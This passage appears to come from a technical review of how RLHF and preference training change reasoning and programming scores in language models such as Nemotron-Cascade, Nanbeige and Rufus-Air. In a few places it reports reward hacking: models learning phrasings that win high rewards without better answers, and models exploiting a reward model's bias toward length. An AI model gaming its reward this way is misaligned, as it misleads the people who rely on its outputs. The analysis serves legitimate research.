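The differences in brackets come from subtracting one score from the other. For the 14B model, three of them don't match the differences that Wang and colleagues print. For example, they give its Arena-Hard gain as 19.2 points, but their scores imply 16.2. The scores are probably right, because the same starting values fit the total gains that the paper reports for the whole pipeline.

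The programming gain is much too large to be noise. On the 454 problems of LiveCodeBench v6, it amounts to 42 to 48 more correct solutions per run through the set. Scores on version 5 rose by similar amounts, but this is weak confirmation because its 279 problems cover part of the same period as version 6. Excluding those problems from version 6 gives a better check. On the remaining 175, the published scores imply that the 8B thinking model improved from about 52% to 63%.

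Wang and colleagues broke down the unified model's results further, by difficulty and topic. The model improved on easy, medium and hard problems and in all five topics they labelled: mathematics, strings, graphs, data structures and geometry. The later mathematics stage, by contrast, helped mainly with mathematics, graphs and geometry. The unified model's gain was spread so evenly that it looks more like a change in general working habits than new knowledge of particular algorithms.

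The evidence for mathematics is weaker. None of the six AIME gains reaches the threshold of about 4 points estimated earlier for a paired comparison on 30 questions. Pooling the two exams lowers the threshold to about 3 points, which only the 8B thinking model reaches, with an average gain of 3.05. All six changes are positive, but the models answered the same 60 questions and learned from much the same data, so the six results aren't independent.

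MMLU and MMLU-Pro have about 14,000 and 12,000 questions, enough to detect smaller changes. MMLU scores barely changed, while MMLU-Pro scores rose by 1.7 to 3.4 points, which is roughly what one would expect if RLHF improved reasoning without adding knowledge. The next stage, which rewarded literal instruction-following, removed most of the MMLU-Pro gain in all three models but left nearly all of the programming gain.

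### How large was the programming gain?

RLHF improved contest programming more than the dedicated code stage did. The 8B thinking model's LiveCodeBench v6 score rose by 14.7 points from SFT to the finished model, with 10.6 points gained during RLHF and 2.9 during the code stage. The same pattern held for the other two models. In mathematics, the dedicated stage helped more than RLHF, raising the 8B thinking model's AIME 2025 score by 7.9 points compared with 3.5.

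After RLHF, the 14B model also scored nearly as high in programming as its teacher. During SFT, the models had imitated programming solutions written by versions of DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. The later version, R1-0528, scores 73.3 on LiveCodeBench v6. The 14B model scored 63.1 after SFT and 72.3 after RLHF. This supports the idea that imitation had already taught it many of the skills it needed, and that RLHF made them more dependable.

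But RLHF had the advantage of being applied first. If the SFT models' answers were often rambling or repetitive, almost any reward that discouraged this might have produced a large early gain. Wang and colleagues credit the improvement to less verbosity and repetition. If the code stage had come directly after SFT, it might have gained many of the same points, leaving RLHF little to add.

### Was it transfer?

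The RLHF practice set contained no mathematics prompts, so the mathematics gains are the strongest candidate for transfer, although they were small and uncertain. The set may still have included science prompts, some of which probably involved calculation. That possibility weakens the case for transfer in mathematics and makes it harder to call the GPQA Diamond gain a side effect.

Wang and colleagues describe the RLHF practice set in one passage as a subset of the reward model's preference data that excludes mathematics and competitive programming, and in another as having no code-related prompts at all. The preference data included HelpSteer3, whose prompts cover everyday coding requests such as refactoring a C function. If the first description is right, these prompts could have stayed in the practice set, and RLHF would have included ordinary programming. The gain on contest problems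 would then be transfer between two kinds of programming, which is much less surprising than transfer from letters and travel advice.

Anyone can test this by counting the coding prompts in the RLHF data and the reward model's training data, both of which Wang and colleagues have released.

The practice set may have contained no code, but the reward model's training data included technical comparisons. Of its 82,000 training pairs, 10,000 came from HelpSteer2 and 36,000 from HelpSteer3. The reward model scored 98.4% in the reasoning category of RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers. A reward model that recognises sound reasoning this well might reinforce habits that help with mathematics and code, even when it scores answers on other subjects.

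The remaining 36,000 or so pairs may have helped the model stay on topic. Wang and colleagues made them by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite prompts to be slightly off topic. The stronger of two models answered the altered prompt to supply the rejected answer, and the weaker model supplied the chosen one. A reward model can learn from such pairs to penalise a polished answer that strays from the question. This has more to do with following the prompt than with taste, and it could plausibly apply to programming problems.

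The case for transfer in *Llama-Nemotron* has a similar weakness. Its researchers emphasise that they had not optimised the data or reward model for technical subjects. But HelpSteer2's annotators rated answers for correctness as well as helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A preference for correct answers, which is different from a preference for a pleasant style, may carry over from everyday questions to technical ones.

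### Reports from 2026

The Nanbeige LLM Lab, part of the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, reports the clearest new gain in *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026). After SFT, its 3-billion-parameter model went through two stages of preference training, the first in thinking mode and the second mainly on non-thinking answers to general queries. The researchers tested every checkpoint in thinking mode with the same settings.

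| Benchmark | After SFT | After first preference stage | After second preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (contest programming) | 65.5 | 68.5 | 72.1 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning about long documents) | 50.0 | 53.0 | 57.0 |
| PinchBench-V2 (tasks for a personal assistant with tools) | 55.9 | 71.1 | 75.5 |

In the second stage, contest programming scores rose by a further 3.6 points in thinking mode, although most of the training was on short answers to general queries. The researchers argue that avoiding repetition, keeping to the required format and stopping properly are habits shared by both modes. They call the effect "trajectory-level regularization" and say it helps the model use its existing reasoning abilities more reliably. Their explanation resembles NVIDIA's conjecture about existing skills but adds a mechanism.

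These habits were partly intended, however. The reward model favoured answers that were correct, relevant, well formatted and properly finished, and it discouraged repetition. The gain in programming may still have been unplanned.

*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* also shows why it matters to isolate a stage. A separate comparison across the whole reinforcement-learning pipeline shows higher accuracy with fewer tokens on six benchmarks, but that pipeline included later stages that penalised unnecessarily long reasoning and rewarded useful tool calls. The finished model scores 72.5 on LiveCodeBench v6, only 0.4 points more than after the preference stages. If the evaluation settings were the same, almost all of the gain in contest programming came before the reasoning stage, which the total alone would not show.

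Amazon reported very different results in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). It trained a 106-billion-parameter model and put RLHF last, after SFT and six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction-following and tool use. The RLHF stage used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and an open 8-billion-parameter reward model. It raised the score on Arena-Hard v2, a newer version of the test, from 83.1 to 89.1 on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing. Math scores did not improve, with AIME 2024 falling from 85.0 to 83.75 and AIME 2025 staying at 90.0. IFBench rose slightly, from 80.0 to 80.7.

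The orderly-trajectories explanation predicts this result if the earlier stages had already taught the model to finish its work. But the recipe also differs from Nemotron-Cascade's in ways that could explain the result. The Nemotron-Cascade models had about 800 steps of RLHF, whereas Chang and colleagues used a checkpoint from step 29. They also used a much smaller reward model and included a penalty for long answers in the score. No one has tested which of these differences matters.

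NVIDIA's successor recipe, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, is a further hint that the effect of RLHF depends on the model's starting point. It applies RLHF after instruction-following training, a mixed stage that includes tool use, and a stage in which the model learns from "teachers", earlier checkpoints chosen for their strength in particular areas. NVIDIA reports that RLHF then improved Arena-Hard scores without reducing performance elsewhere, but does not claim the broad reasoning gains it reported for the first version.

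One of the teachers had received RLHF directly after SFT, the same order that had worked so well before. For mathematics, however, the researchers chose the SFT checkpoint itself, crediting its carefully prepared training data. They would probably have chosen the RLHF checkpoint if RLHF had made the model noticeably better at mathematics. This suggests, though only indirectly, that better SFT can leave preference training with less to improve.

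### What these comparisons leave open

A before-and-after comparison shows that a model changed during a training stage, but not that preferences caused the change. To show that, developers would need to give a second copy of the SFT model the same amount of training with a different reward. Each Nemotron-Cascade model generated roughly 800,000 answers during RLHF (800 steps, 128 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt). A useful control would generate as many answers but be rewarded only for finishing within the same token limit. If it also gained 10 points on LiveCodeBench, that gain would not require preference data.

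Such a control would be useful because other rewards also produce gains outside their subject. *Llama-Nemotron* reports that fewer than 120 steps of training on verifiable instructions improved scores on reasoning benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues trained the 8B thinking model on mathematics, its LiveCodeBench v6 score rose by 2.2 points. But their instruction-following stage lowered the same model's AIME 2025 score by 2.8 points and its LiveCodeBench v6 score by 1.4.

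The choice of checkpoint can also inflate small gains. Developers save many checkpoints during training and may keep the one with the best scores, which are partly due to luck. In earlier measurements, the standard deviation of an AIME score averaged over eight samples was 2.0 points, which implies about 0.7 for the 64 samples used in Nemotron-Cascade. Among ten equally good checkpoints, the highest-scoring one would be about 1.1 points above their average by chance. This exceeds the 14B model's gain of 0.7 on AIME 2025, but could explain only a small part of the programming gains.

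*Llama-Nemotron* selected checkpoints using a subset of its reasoning benchmarks. Wang and colleagues picked the best checkpoint of each run when comparing RLHF techniques, and list checkpoint selection among the causes of small changes between later stages. Selection can also hide losses. Before settling on their final recipe, Chang and colleagues tried RLHF on unfiltered prompts, which noticeably damaged coding, and on HelpSteer3 prompts, which reduced scientific reasoning. Their flat AIME scores come from the version they chose to release.

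In all of these reports, the developers evaluated their own recipes. They chose the benchmarks, the token limits and which intermediate results to publish, and they had an interest in showing that each stage was worthwhile. The errors in the printed differences for the 14B model are harmless, but readers can detect them only because Wang and colleagues published the full scores from both stages. Wang and colleagues list only the three finished models for release, not the checkpoints from just before and just after RLHF, so independent researchers would have to repeat the training to rerun the central comparison.

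## What changes in the outputs themselves

Some developers publish truncation rates and token counts alongside their scores. Readers can use these figures to partly check whether preference training makes trajectories more orderly.

### Could finishing more often explain the whole gain?

The most useful figures are in *Nanbeige 4.1-3B* (2026), which describes the predecessor of Nanbeige 4.2-3B. After SFT, this model still repeated itself and reasoned redundantly. The Nanbeige LLM Lab trained a reward model on human preferences, used it to score eight outputs per prompt one at a time, and updated the language model with GRPO. They found that the reward model gave low scores to redundant, repetitive and hard-to-read answers without being specifically trained to.

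On LiveCodeBench v6, truncation fell from 5.27% to 0.38% of outputs, and accuracy rose from 62.0 to 66.0. The extra finished outputs make up 4.9% of the total, so they could add at most 4.9 points if all were correct. Reduced truncation could therefore explain the entire 4-point gain, but how much it does explain depends on how many of those outputs were correct.

| Share of rescued outputs that are correct | Gain from finishing | Gain left to explain |
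|---|---|---|
| 82% | 4.0 points | 0 |
| 65% | 3.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 30% | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |

Before preference training, about 65% of the model's finished outputs were correct. The outputs that ran out of tokens probably came from harder problems, so if they had finished, an accuracy below 65% seems likelier than one of 82%. Finishing more often therefore probably explains part of the gain, perhaps most of it, but not all. Some of the rest may be noise, since a single run of LiveCodeBench has a standard error of more than 2 points.

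The lab could settle the question by reporting accuracy separately for the problems on which the SFT model ran out of tokens. It could also rerun the SFT model with a much higher token limit. A score of about 66 would mean that the model had only needed more tokens, while a score near 62 would mean that preference training had improved the reasoning itself.

The lab then trained another reward model on pairwise comparisons of code and of chat conversations, and added a stage that rewarded the language model whenever its output beat a reference answer. Arena-Hard v2 rose from 66.6 to 73.8, and Multi-Challenge, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 47.7 to 55.1. The contest programming score on LiveCodeBench v6 stayed almost the same, at 65.6, even though the comparisons included code. The orderly-trajectories explanation predicts this, because only 0.38% of outputs were still unfinished.

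The successor model fits this pattern less well, because its second preference stage raised its LiveCodeBench v6 score by 3.6 points. The same account would explain that gain only if many of the model's outputs were still disorderly after the first stage.

### How a score for the answer changes the reasoning

In Nemotron-Cascade, RLHF made the hidden reasoning much shorter, although the reward model normally scored only the final answer. GRPO applies the answer's reward to the reasoning as well, so muddled reasoning becomes less likely if it leads to a muddled answer. Training on preferences between final answers therefore makes the reasoning tidier only where that produces better answers. If the model rambles for 10,000 tokens and then writes an excellent answer, the update reinforces the rambling.

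Other parts of the recipe affect the reasoning more directly. The low scores for unfinished outputs discouraged reasoning longer than 12,000 tokens, although the benchmarks later allowed 64,000. Some developers exclude unfinished outputs from the update, a practice called overlong filtering. Wang and colleagues kept them in to encourage shorter outputs.

The rule against mixing languages is harsher, and it changes how GRPO treats the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose four answers would score 1, 2, 2 and 3, but one of the 2s contains a Chinese word. If the lowest score in the batch is 1, that answer receives −9 instead.

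| Answer | Score without the rule | Credit | Score with the rule | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 1 | −1.4 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Average | 2 | 0 | 2 | +0.6 |
| Average, with a Chinese word | 2 | 0 | −9 | −1.7 |
| Best | 3 | +1.4 | 3 | +0.8 |

The update now makes even the weakest English answer more likely, and the gap in credit between the best and the weakest shrinks from 2.8 to 0.4. On such a prompt, the model learns to keep to one language but learns very little about which answer people would prefer. A very low score for an unfinished output has the same effect. The rules should therefore matter most early in training, when many outputs break them, and the preferences more as violations become rare. Tracking LiveCodeBench scores and rule violations together during RLHF would show which phase produced the gain.

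### Reasoning length after each stage

Wang and colleagues also tracked how many reasoning tokens the unified 8B model used on LiveCodeBench v6, dividing the problems into easy, medium and hard.

| Training stage | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Sharply lower | Higher at every difficulty |
| Instruction-following | Lower by another 20% | Lower by half a point |
| Mathematics | Higher | Higher on medium problems |
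| Code | Substantially higher | Higher on medium and hard problems |

RLHF shortened the reasoning and raised accuracy, but the mathematics and code stages then raised accuracy further by making the reasoning longer again, so shorter reasoning was evidently not better in itself. Probably RLHF removed wasted tokens and those later stages added useful ones. The instruction-following stage supports this reading, because it shortened the reasoning by another fifth without any gain in accuracy, apparently because little waste was left by then.

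The orderly-trajectories explanation fits easy problems less well. Wang and colleagues report that RLHF shortened the reasoning on simpler questions, where most outputs were presumably already finishing. This shortening looks more like the effect of a length penalty.

A few very long outputs can distort average length. Suppose 5% of outputs loop for 60,000 tokens and the rest take 5,000. The average is 7,750 tokens. If training removes only the loops, the average falls by about 35% even though the other outputs haven't changed. The median would be much less sensitive to such loops.

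### Do preferences shorten reasoning by themselves?

For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used a generative reward model that compares two answers and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. When NVIDIA trained on these scores alone, outputs quickly grew longer. Most of the growth was in the reasoning, which was not part of the reward model's input, so a reward-model bias toward long answers doesn't fully explain it. NVIDIA compares the growth to how models learn to reason longer for higher rewards in mathematics, but notes that the prompts used in RLHF rarely need so much reasoning.

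Reward models can also have a direct bias towards long answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes how models exploit this bias during RLHF, and proposes multiplying the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a penalty. Length then has less effect on the final score when the answer's original reward is small.

NVIDIA's remedy was to add length terms to the reward. For each of the 16 responses to a prompt, it computes

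$$w_i=1-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the length of the response's reasoning. The shortest reasoning gets a weight of 1 and the longest gets 0. NVIDIA calculates a separate weight for the length of the answer, then adjusts the preference score:

$$R_i=R_i^{\text{base}}+0.5\,\big(w_i^{\text{think}}-\bar w^{\text{think}}\big)+0.5\,\big(w_i^{\text{answer}}-\bar w^{\text{answer}}\big)$$

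The bars mark averages over all responses to that prompt. If four responses used 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 10,000 reasoning tokens, the reasoning term would change their scores by +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28.

The response with the shortest reasoning also gains a conciseness bonus of another 0.5 if its preference score is in the top 20% for that prompt, and the response with the shortest answer can earn the same bonus. The top-20% requirement prevents the model from earning the bonus with a short, poor answer. In total, a response could gain 2 points over another response from brevity alone, half the range of the helpfulness scale.

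NVIDIA reports that these terms reduced verbosity by 30% without loss of accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses them too. The terms penalize length rather than disorder, so they continue to favor shorter responses even when every response is already orderly. The formula compares each response only with the shortest and longest for the same prompt, so a shortest response of 2,000 tokens gets the same advantage over the longest whether the longest has 2,100 tokens or 10,000.

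The original Nemotron-Cascade had no such formula, but its 12,000-token limit also favored shorter outputs. When Wang and colleagues tried the same recipe with reward models of different sizes, outputs grew longer with a 7-billion-parameter model and stayed much steadier in length with a 72-billion-parameter one. Preferences can thus lengthen outputs or help restrain them, depending on what the reward model has learned. None of these results shows how much of Nemotron-Cascade's gain would remain without the limit.

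### Length penalties without preference data

Experiments on efficient reasoning come closest to the missing control because they train models to be brief without preference data. However, nearly all of them also reward correct answers, which could raise accuracy by itself.

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on mathematics problems with a simple length penalty. Any output over a fixed limit, such as 4,000 tokens, received no reward. Within the limit, the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

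With ordinary GRPO, outputs became shorter but accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. Early in training, all 16 outputs scored zero on nearly half of the prompts, mostly because they were too long. GRPO relies on score differences within a group, so the model learned nothing from these prompts and learned mainly from problems it could already solve with short outputs. Later, every output succeeded on about 40% of prompts, which again left no differences to learn from, and the model settled at around 2,000 tokens without using the rest of its token limit.

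Liu and colleagues kept the penalty but changed the training algorithm. They discarded prompts on which all outputs succeeded or all failed, scaled rewards across the whole batch instead of within each group, and allowed larger increases in the probability of rare tokens. The model quickly shortened its outputs, then lengthened them again to use the available tokens. Its accuracy returned to the original level with outputs more than 70% shorter.

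*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies a length penalty more selectively. It estimates the value of each reasoning step by how much the step raises the model's probability of the correct answer, then places most of the penalty on steps that contribute little.

| Experiment | Reward | Change in length | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, ordinary GRPO | Correct within the limit | Fell | Fell |
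| Liu and colleagues, full recipe | Correct within the limit | Down by over 70% | Back to the starting level |
| Liu and colleagues, small training set | Correct within the limit | Down by 55% | Fell on some tasks |
| *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* | Correct, with a penalty on less useful steps | Down by 56.3% | Up by 4.3% |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Preferred, with length terms | Verbosity down by 30% | No loss |

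These results show that a model can become much more concise without preference data and keep its accuracy. They don't reproduce Nemotron-Cascade's 10-point gain in contest programming, even with a reward for correctness. This is some evidence against the idea that a length penalty alone produced that gain, but it isn't decisive because the experiments used different starting models. Shortening outputs helps little when a model already finishes nearly all of them under a generous limit, but Wang and colleagues found that small and medium-sized SFT checkpoints left 15 to 20% of AIME outputs incomplete at 32,000 tokens.

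The training stage at which developers apply a length limit may matter as much as how they enforce it. Nemotron-Cascade's mathematics stage began with a limit of 24,000 tokens, which 30 to 50% of outputs initially exceeded. Wang and colleagues left these outputs out of the update because treating them as failures could penalize long reasoning on difficult problems and cause a sharp drop in performance. During RLHF, they used a limit half as long and treated outputs that exceeded it as failures, and mathematics scores rose slightly.

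A likely reason is that a request for a letter almost never needs 12,000 tokens. An output that long is probably rambling, whereas a long attempt at a hard mathematics problem may be on the right track. Teaching a model to finish could therefore be safer on general queries than on mathematics problems. To test this, developers could apply the same reward for finishing to general queries in one run and to mathematics problems in another, then compare the two models on mathematics.

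### When brevity costs accuracy

A fixed penalty does the most damage to problems that need long work. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) explains why with a simple model in which training maximises

$$J(L)=\mathrm{Acc}(L)-\mu L$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(L)$ is accuracy at length $L$ and $\mu$ is the penalty per token. The best length under this reward is the point where one more token adds exactly $\mu$ to accuracy. If accuracy is still rising there, the model stops too soon.

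Suppose accuracy on two kinds of problem approaches 80% as length $L$, in thousands of tokens, grows, following $0.8(1-e^{-L/4})$ on quick problems and $0.8(1-e^{-L/16})$ on slow ones. With a penalty of 2 points per thousand tokens, the model stops at 9,200 tokens on quick problems, where accuracy is 72%, 8 points below the limit. On slow problems it stops at 14,700 tokens, where accuracy is 48%, 32 points below the limit.

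*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy collapses once outputs become shorter than the model needs. Many researchers therefore make the length penalty depend on difficulty. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes methods that withhold the penalty where it might harm accuracy, or adjust its strength as the model's accuracy changes. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that tightens the length limit only on questions the model already answers reliably, which shortened the 7B model's outputs by another 11%.

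Penalizing unfinished outputs can encourage guessing. In early experiments for *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), about 10% of outputs were abnormally long because of excessive repetition. In response, the researchers scored correct answers 1, wrong answers 0 and overlong outputs −1. This discourages loops, but it also scores a quick guess above a serious attempt that runs out of tokens. Truncation would fall whether the model looped less or guessed more, so a lower truncation rate doesn't prove that its reasoning has improved.

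### Less variety and repeated attempts

More orderly outputs may be more alike. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF produced less varied answers to the same prompt than SFT did. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used the measures from that study to compare several newer training methods in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts, then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts. One measure of variety was one minus the average similarity in meaning between the summaries.

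SFT on the Reddit data gave the most varied summaries. Variety in meaning fell to 0.23 with DPO and 0.32 with ORPO, a related method that needs no reference model. PPO and GRPO scored about 0.10 higher, perhaps because the model explores new answers during training. Models trained on answers from a single larger model scored lowest, at 0.06 to 0.07, so imitating one teacher can narrow a model's outputs more than ordinary preference training does.

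DPO's advantage over GRPO also disappeared on other material. Against human summaries of Reddit posts, the DPO model won 89.9% of comparisons and the GRPO model won 62.6%. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, they won 58.1% and 58.8%. Much of what the DPO model learned was evidently specific to Reddit summaries.

It is unclear how far these results apply to reasoning, because Karouzos and colleagues measured variety only in summaries and caution that coding and other reasoning tasks may behave differently. In mathematics, a loss of variety can do harm if the model tries fewer methods, though not if only its wording becomes less varied. Suppose a model solves a hard problem only by an unusual method that it tries in 2% of attempts. Its pass@100 is then 87%. If preference training makes the method 20 times rarer, pass@1 drops by 1.9 points, while pass@100 falls to 10%.

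This matters for systems that search over many attempts. On problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, Wang and colleagues had their 14B model write 20 candidate solutions per subtask in each of up to 50 rounds. It reached silver-medal level, so the finished model had kept some useful variety. But RLHF was only its first reinforcement-learning stage, and the published scores from before and after RLHF cover single attempts, not pass@k, so they don't show how RLHF itself affected that variety.

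Training that doesn't use preferences can also narrow a model's outputs. Wang and colleagues found that training on verifiable instructions reduced entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Later training on mathematics and code, with sampling made more random, restored it. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* likewise reports that some training with verifiable rewards lowers entropy, shortens reasoning and can harm performance in mathematics.

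Liu and colleagues identified one way this happens. GRPO usually limits, or clips, how far a single update can change a token's probability. In their experiments, clipping affected only about 1% of tokens, but many of these were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Clipping stopped the model from learning to use them more. When they raised the upper limit, entropy recovered after an initial fall. Nemotron-Cascade avoids this problem by making only one update per batch, so clipping never occurs.

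Shorter outputs can make up for some loss of variety, because more attempts fit into the same number of tokens. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in 10. If its outputs become 70% shorter, it can make 33 attempts with the same number of tokens, and the chance rises to 97% as long as the attempts remain independent. Liu and colleagues saw a similar benefit on AIME 2024, where their model's accuracy was 27% higher than the original's in the same amount of time. Their recipe included steps to preserve variety, so an RLHF recipe that shortens outputs without such steps might gain less.

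## Experiments that change one ingredient

To find out which part of a fine-tuning recipe matters, researchers can keep most of it fixed and vary the reward model, the algorithm, the pairs of answers or the prompts.

### An early test on programming

The AI company Anthropic ran the first such test of transfer to programming. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied ordinary conversational RLHF to models they had fine-tuned on Python code from GitHub. Crowdworkers provided the comparisons by chatting with models and choosing between two replies at each turn. No one had asked them to test programming, and most probably lacked the expertise, so the comparisons contained very little code.

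Bai and colleagues then tested the models on HumanEval, in which a model completes a Python function from its first line and description. RLHF lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the larger ones, up to 52 billion parameters. It had the same effect on general language tests. Part of the difference between sizes may come from the data, because the crowdworkers had mostly judged replies from 52-billion-parameter models. The results for 3 billion parameters are missing because RLHF was unstable at that size.

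For the largest model, the researchers also measured pass@k. RLHF makes outputs less varied, so a single sampling setting could have favoured one version. They therefore tried ten settings for each version and kept the best at each $k$. RLHF improved the score at every $k$ from 1 to 100. The gain at pass@100 might suggest that the model had learned to solve new problems.

A simple control indicates instead that the original code model already had most of the ability that RLHF brought out, even at pass@100. The researchers gave the code model a prompt that described a helpful, honest assistant and showed a few short conversations, including a couple of coding examples. The prompt ended with the start of the assistant's reply, in which the assistant said it had tested the function and knew it was correct. With this prompt, the code model did slightly better than the RLHF model. The prompt can't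 have added much ability, because it changed none of the model's parameters and two examples can hardly teach a model to program.

The researchers also put buggy code in the context, which usually makes models write worse code. The RLHF models then did no better than the code models they started from. If RLHF had taught them to check their work, they should have done better. More likely, it made them write more of the kind of code found in good answers, and the buggy examples cancelled out this effect.

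After RLHF, the models predicted the text of answers on the programming site Stack Overflow less accurately but distinguished popular answers from unpopular ones more clearly. This is roughly what one would expect if RLHF reweights what a model has already learned.

HumanEval is a small test and the gains were modest, so the trend across model sizes is better evidence than the result at any one size. The experiment shows that preference training can elicit programming ability, but replies during RLHF were limited to 128 tokens, so it doesn't show how such training affects long reasoning.

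The same control would take little effort to run on a thinking model. NVIDIA could prompt the Nemotron-Cascade SFT checkpoint to finish, avoid repetition and stay on topic, then measure how much of the 10-point gain on LiveCodeBench the prompt recovers.

### Does a better reward model help?

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same comparisons. They used each one for RLHF on the same reasoning model, AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B. The model trained with the largest reward model scored about 3 points higher on AIME 2025 than the one trained with the smallest. Programming scores differed by less than 1 point.

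The three-point difference on AIME could be noise, but training with the smallest reward model led to much worse results on Arena-Hard under style control and also made outputs longer. Wang and colleagues found that small reward models gave more weight to style and less to overall quality.

The starting model may explain why programming performance barely changed. NVIDIA had already trained AceReason-Nemotron on mathematics and code with verifiable rewards, so its output may have had few sloppy patterns left to correct. The models that gained about 10 points on LiveCodeBench had only been through SFT.

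Longer training with a weak reward model didn't help with mathematics or code either. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF initially stayed stable for only 350 steps. Wang and colleagues extended this to 950 by averaging the loss differently and squeezing extreme rewards into the range from −1 to 1. The extra steps raised the score on Arena-Hard, which is graded by a judge model, from 46.6 to 50.8. Technical scores changed little, with AIME 2025 going from 52.6 to 51.2 and LiveCodeBench v6 from 47.5 to 48.0.

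They also tried these stabilising changes, together with a KL penalty, on the unified 8B model with the 72-billion-parameter reward model. The LiveCodeBench v6 score was 65.7 with them and 65.9 without them. In theory, a KL penalty should shrink any benefit from the reward. But the penalty's weight was only 0.001, and the other changes could have masked its effect, so this is a weak test of that prediction.

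An older study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), suggests that size alone does not make a reward model useful for mathematics. The researchers trained four reward models and used each one with PPO on Tülu 2 13B, a chat model built on Meta's Llama 2, keeping the practice prompts fixed. Two reward models learned only from UltraFeedback's general comparisons, and two from a mixture that added other sources, including a mathematics dataset. The researchers tested mathematics with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

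| Reward model | RewardBench | GSM8K after PPO | Average of all evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The larger reward model added 5 points on GSM8K with UltraFeedback but only half a point with the mixture. The reward model with the best RewardBench score also produced the lowest GSM8K score. RewardBench tests reward models on existing answers, whereas PPO generates new ones and can exploit weaknesses in the reward model that the existing answers don't expose. Wang and colleagues also found that their reward model with the highest RewardBench score did not always produce the best language model.

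### Rewards that can see a wrong digit

The type of reward may matter more than the reward model's size. Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance combined several kinds of reward in one RLHF run in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Programs checked answers to some tasks, such as code. For others, a generative reward model compared the output with a known correct answer or, where none existed, as in creative writing, with the best of several answers from the SFT model.

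Test scores on the program-checked tasks rose throughout training. Scores on tasks with known correct answers rose until about step 2,800, while scores on tasks without them peaked at about step 2,100 and then fell, as the model learned phrasings that earned high rewards without improving its answers. One would expect this pattern if a few overrated outputs come to dominate as training pressure grows. But different tasks received different rewards, so subject matter may explain some of the difference in scores.

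Shen and colleagues also examined how well each reward could detect differences between answers. They sampled five answers to each prompt and measured how many edits were needed to turn one into another. Without a known correct answer, the reward model gave clearly different scores only when the answers differed a lot. The other two rewards also distinguished between nearly identical answers.

A correct mathematical solution can differ from an incorrect one by a single digit. A reward based purely on preferences might well fail to penalise that error, though it could penalise a solution that rambles or never finishes. This supports the idea that preference training improves mathematics by making trajectories more orderly.

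### New answers or stored ones

Ivison and colleagues also compared PPO, which learns from new answers, with DPO, which learns from stored ones, using the same starting model and preference data. Their reasoning score averages GSM8K with a set of difficult general reasoning tasks. Their coding score averages two tests of short Python programs.

| Source of comparisons | Reasoning: DPO | Reasoning: PPO | Coding: DPO | Coding: PPO |
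|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 47.8 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 | 42.4 | 46.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 50.2 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 46.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.6 | 48.6 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher in reasoning and 2.9 points higher in coding. Most of the reasoning advantage comes from one dataset, Nectar, and without it the average falls to 0.3 points. The coding advantage is more consistent, since PPO did better with all five datasets.

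PPO did better than DPO on coding largely because DPO often made the model worse. DPO left the model worse at coding than the SFT model with three of the five datasets, and PPO did so with none. Averaged over the five, PPO raised the coding score by 1.3 points and DPO lowered it by 1.6. This fits the argument that a model forgets less when it trains on its own current outputs, but PPO also adds a separate reward model, which may explain some of the difference.

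The PPO models also wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems far more often than the DPO models did, even when the prompt contained no worked examples. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this may explain the gains in reasoning. Here, working through problems better meant longer outputs, whereas in Nemotron-Cascade it meant shorter ones. Preference training could plausibly correct both the missing steps often seen in chat models from 2023 and the unnecessary steps often seen in thinking models from 2025.

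Stored pairs can also teach a model to ramble. *SimPO* (2024) introduces a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. With $|y|$ as the number of tokens in an answer, it minimises

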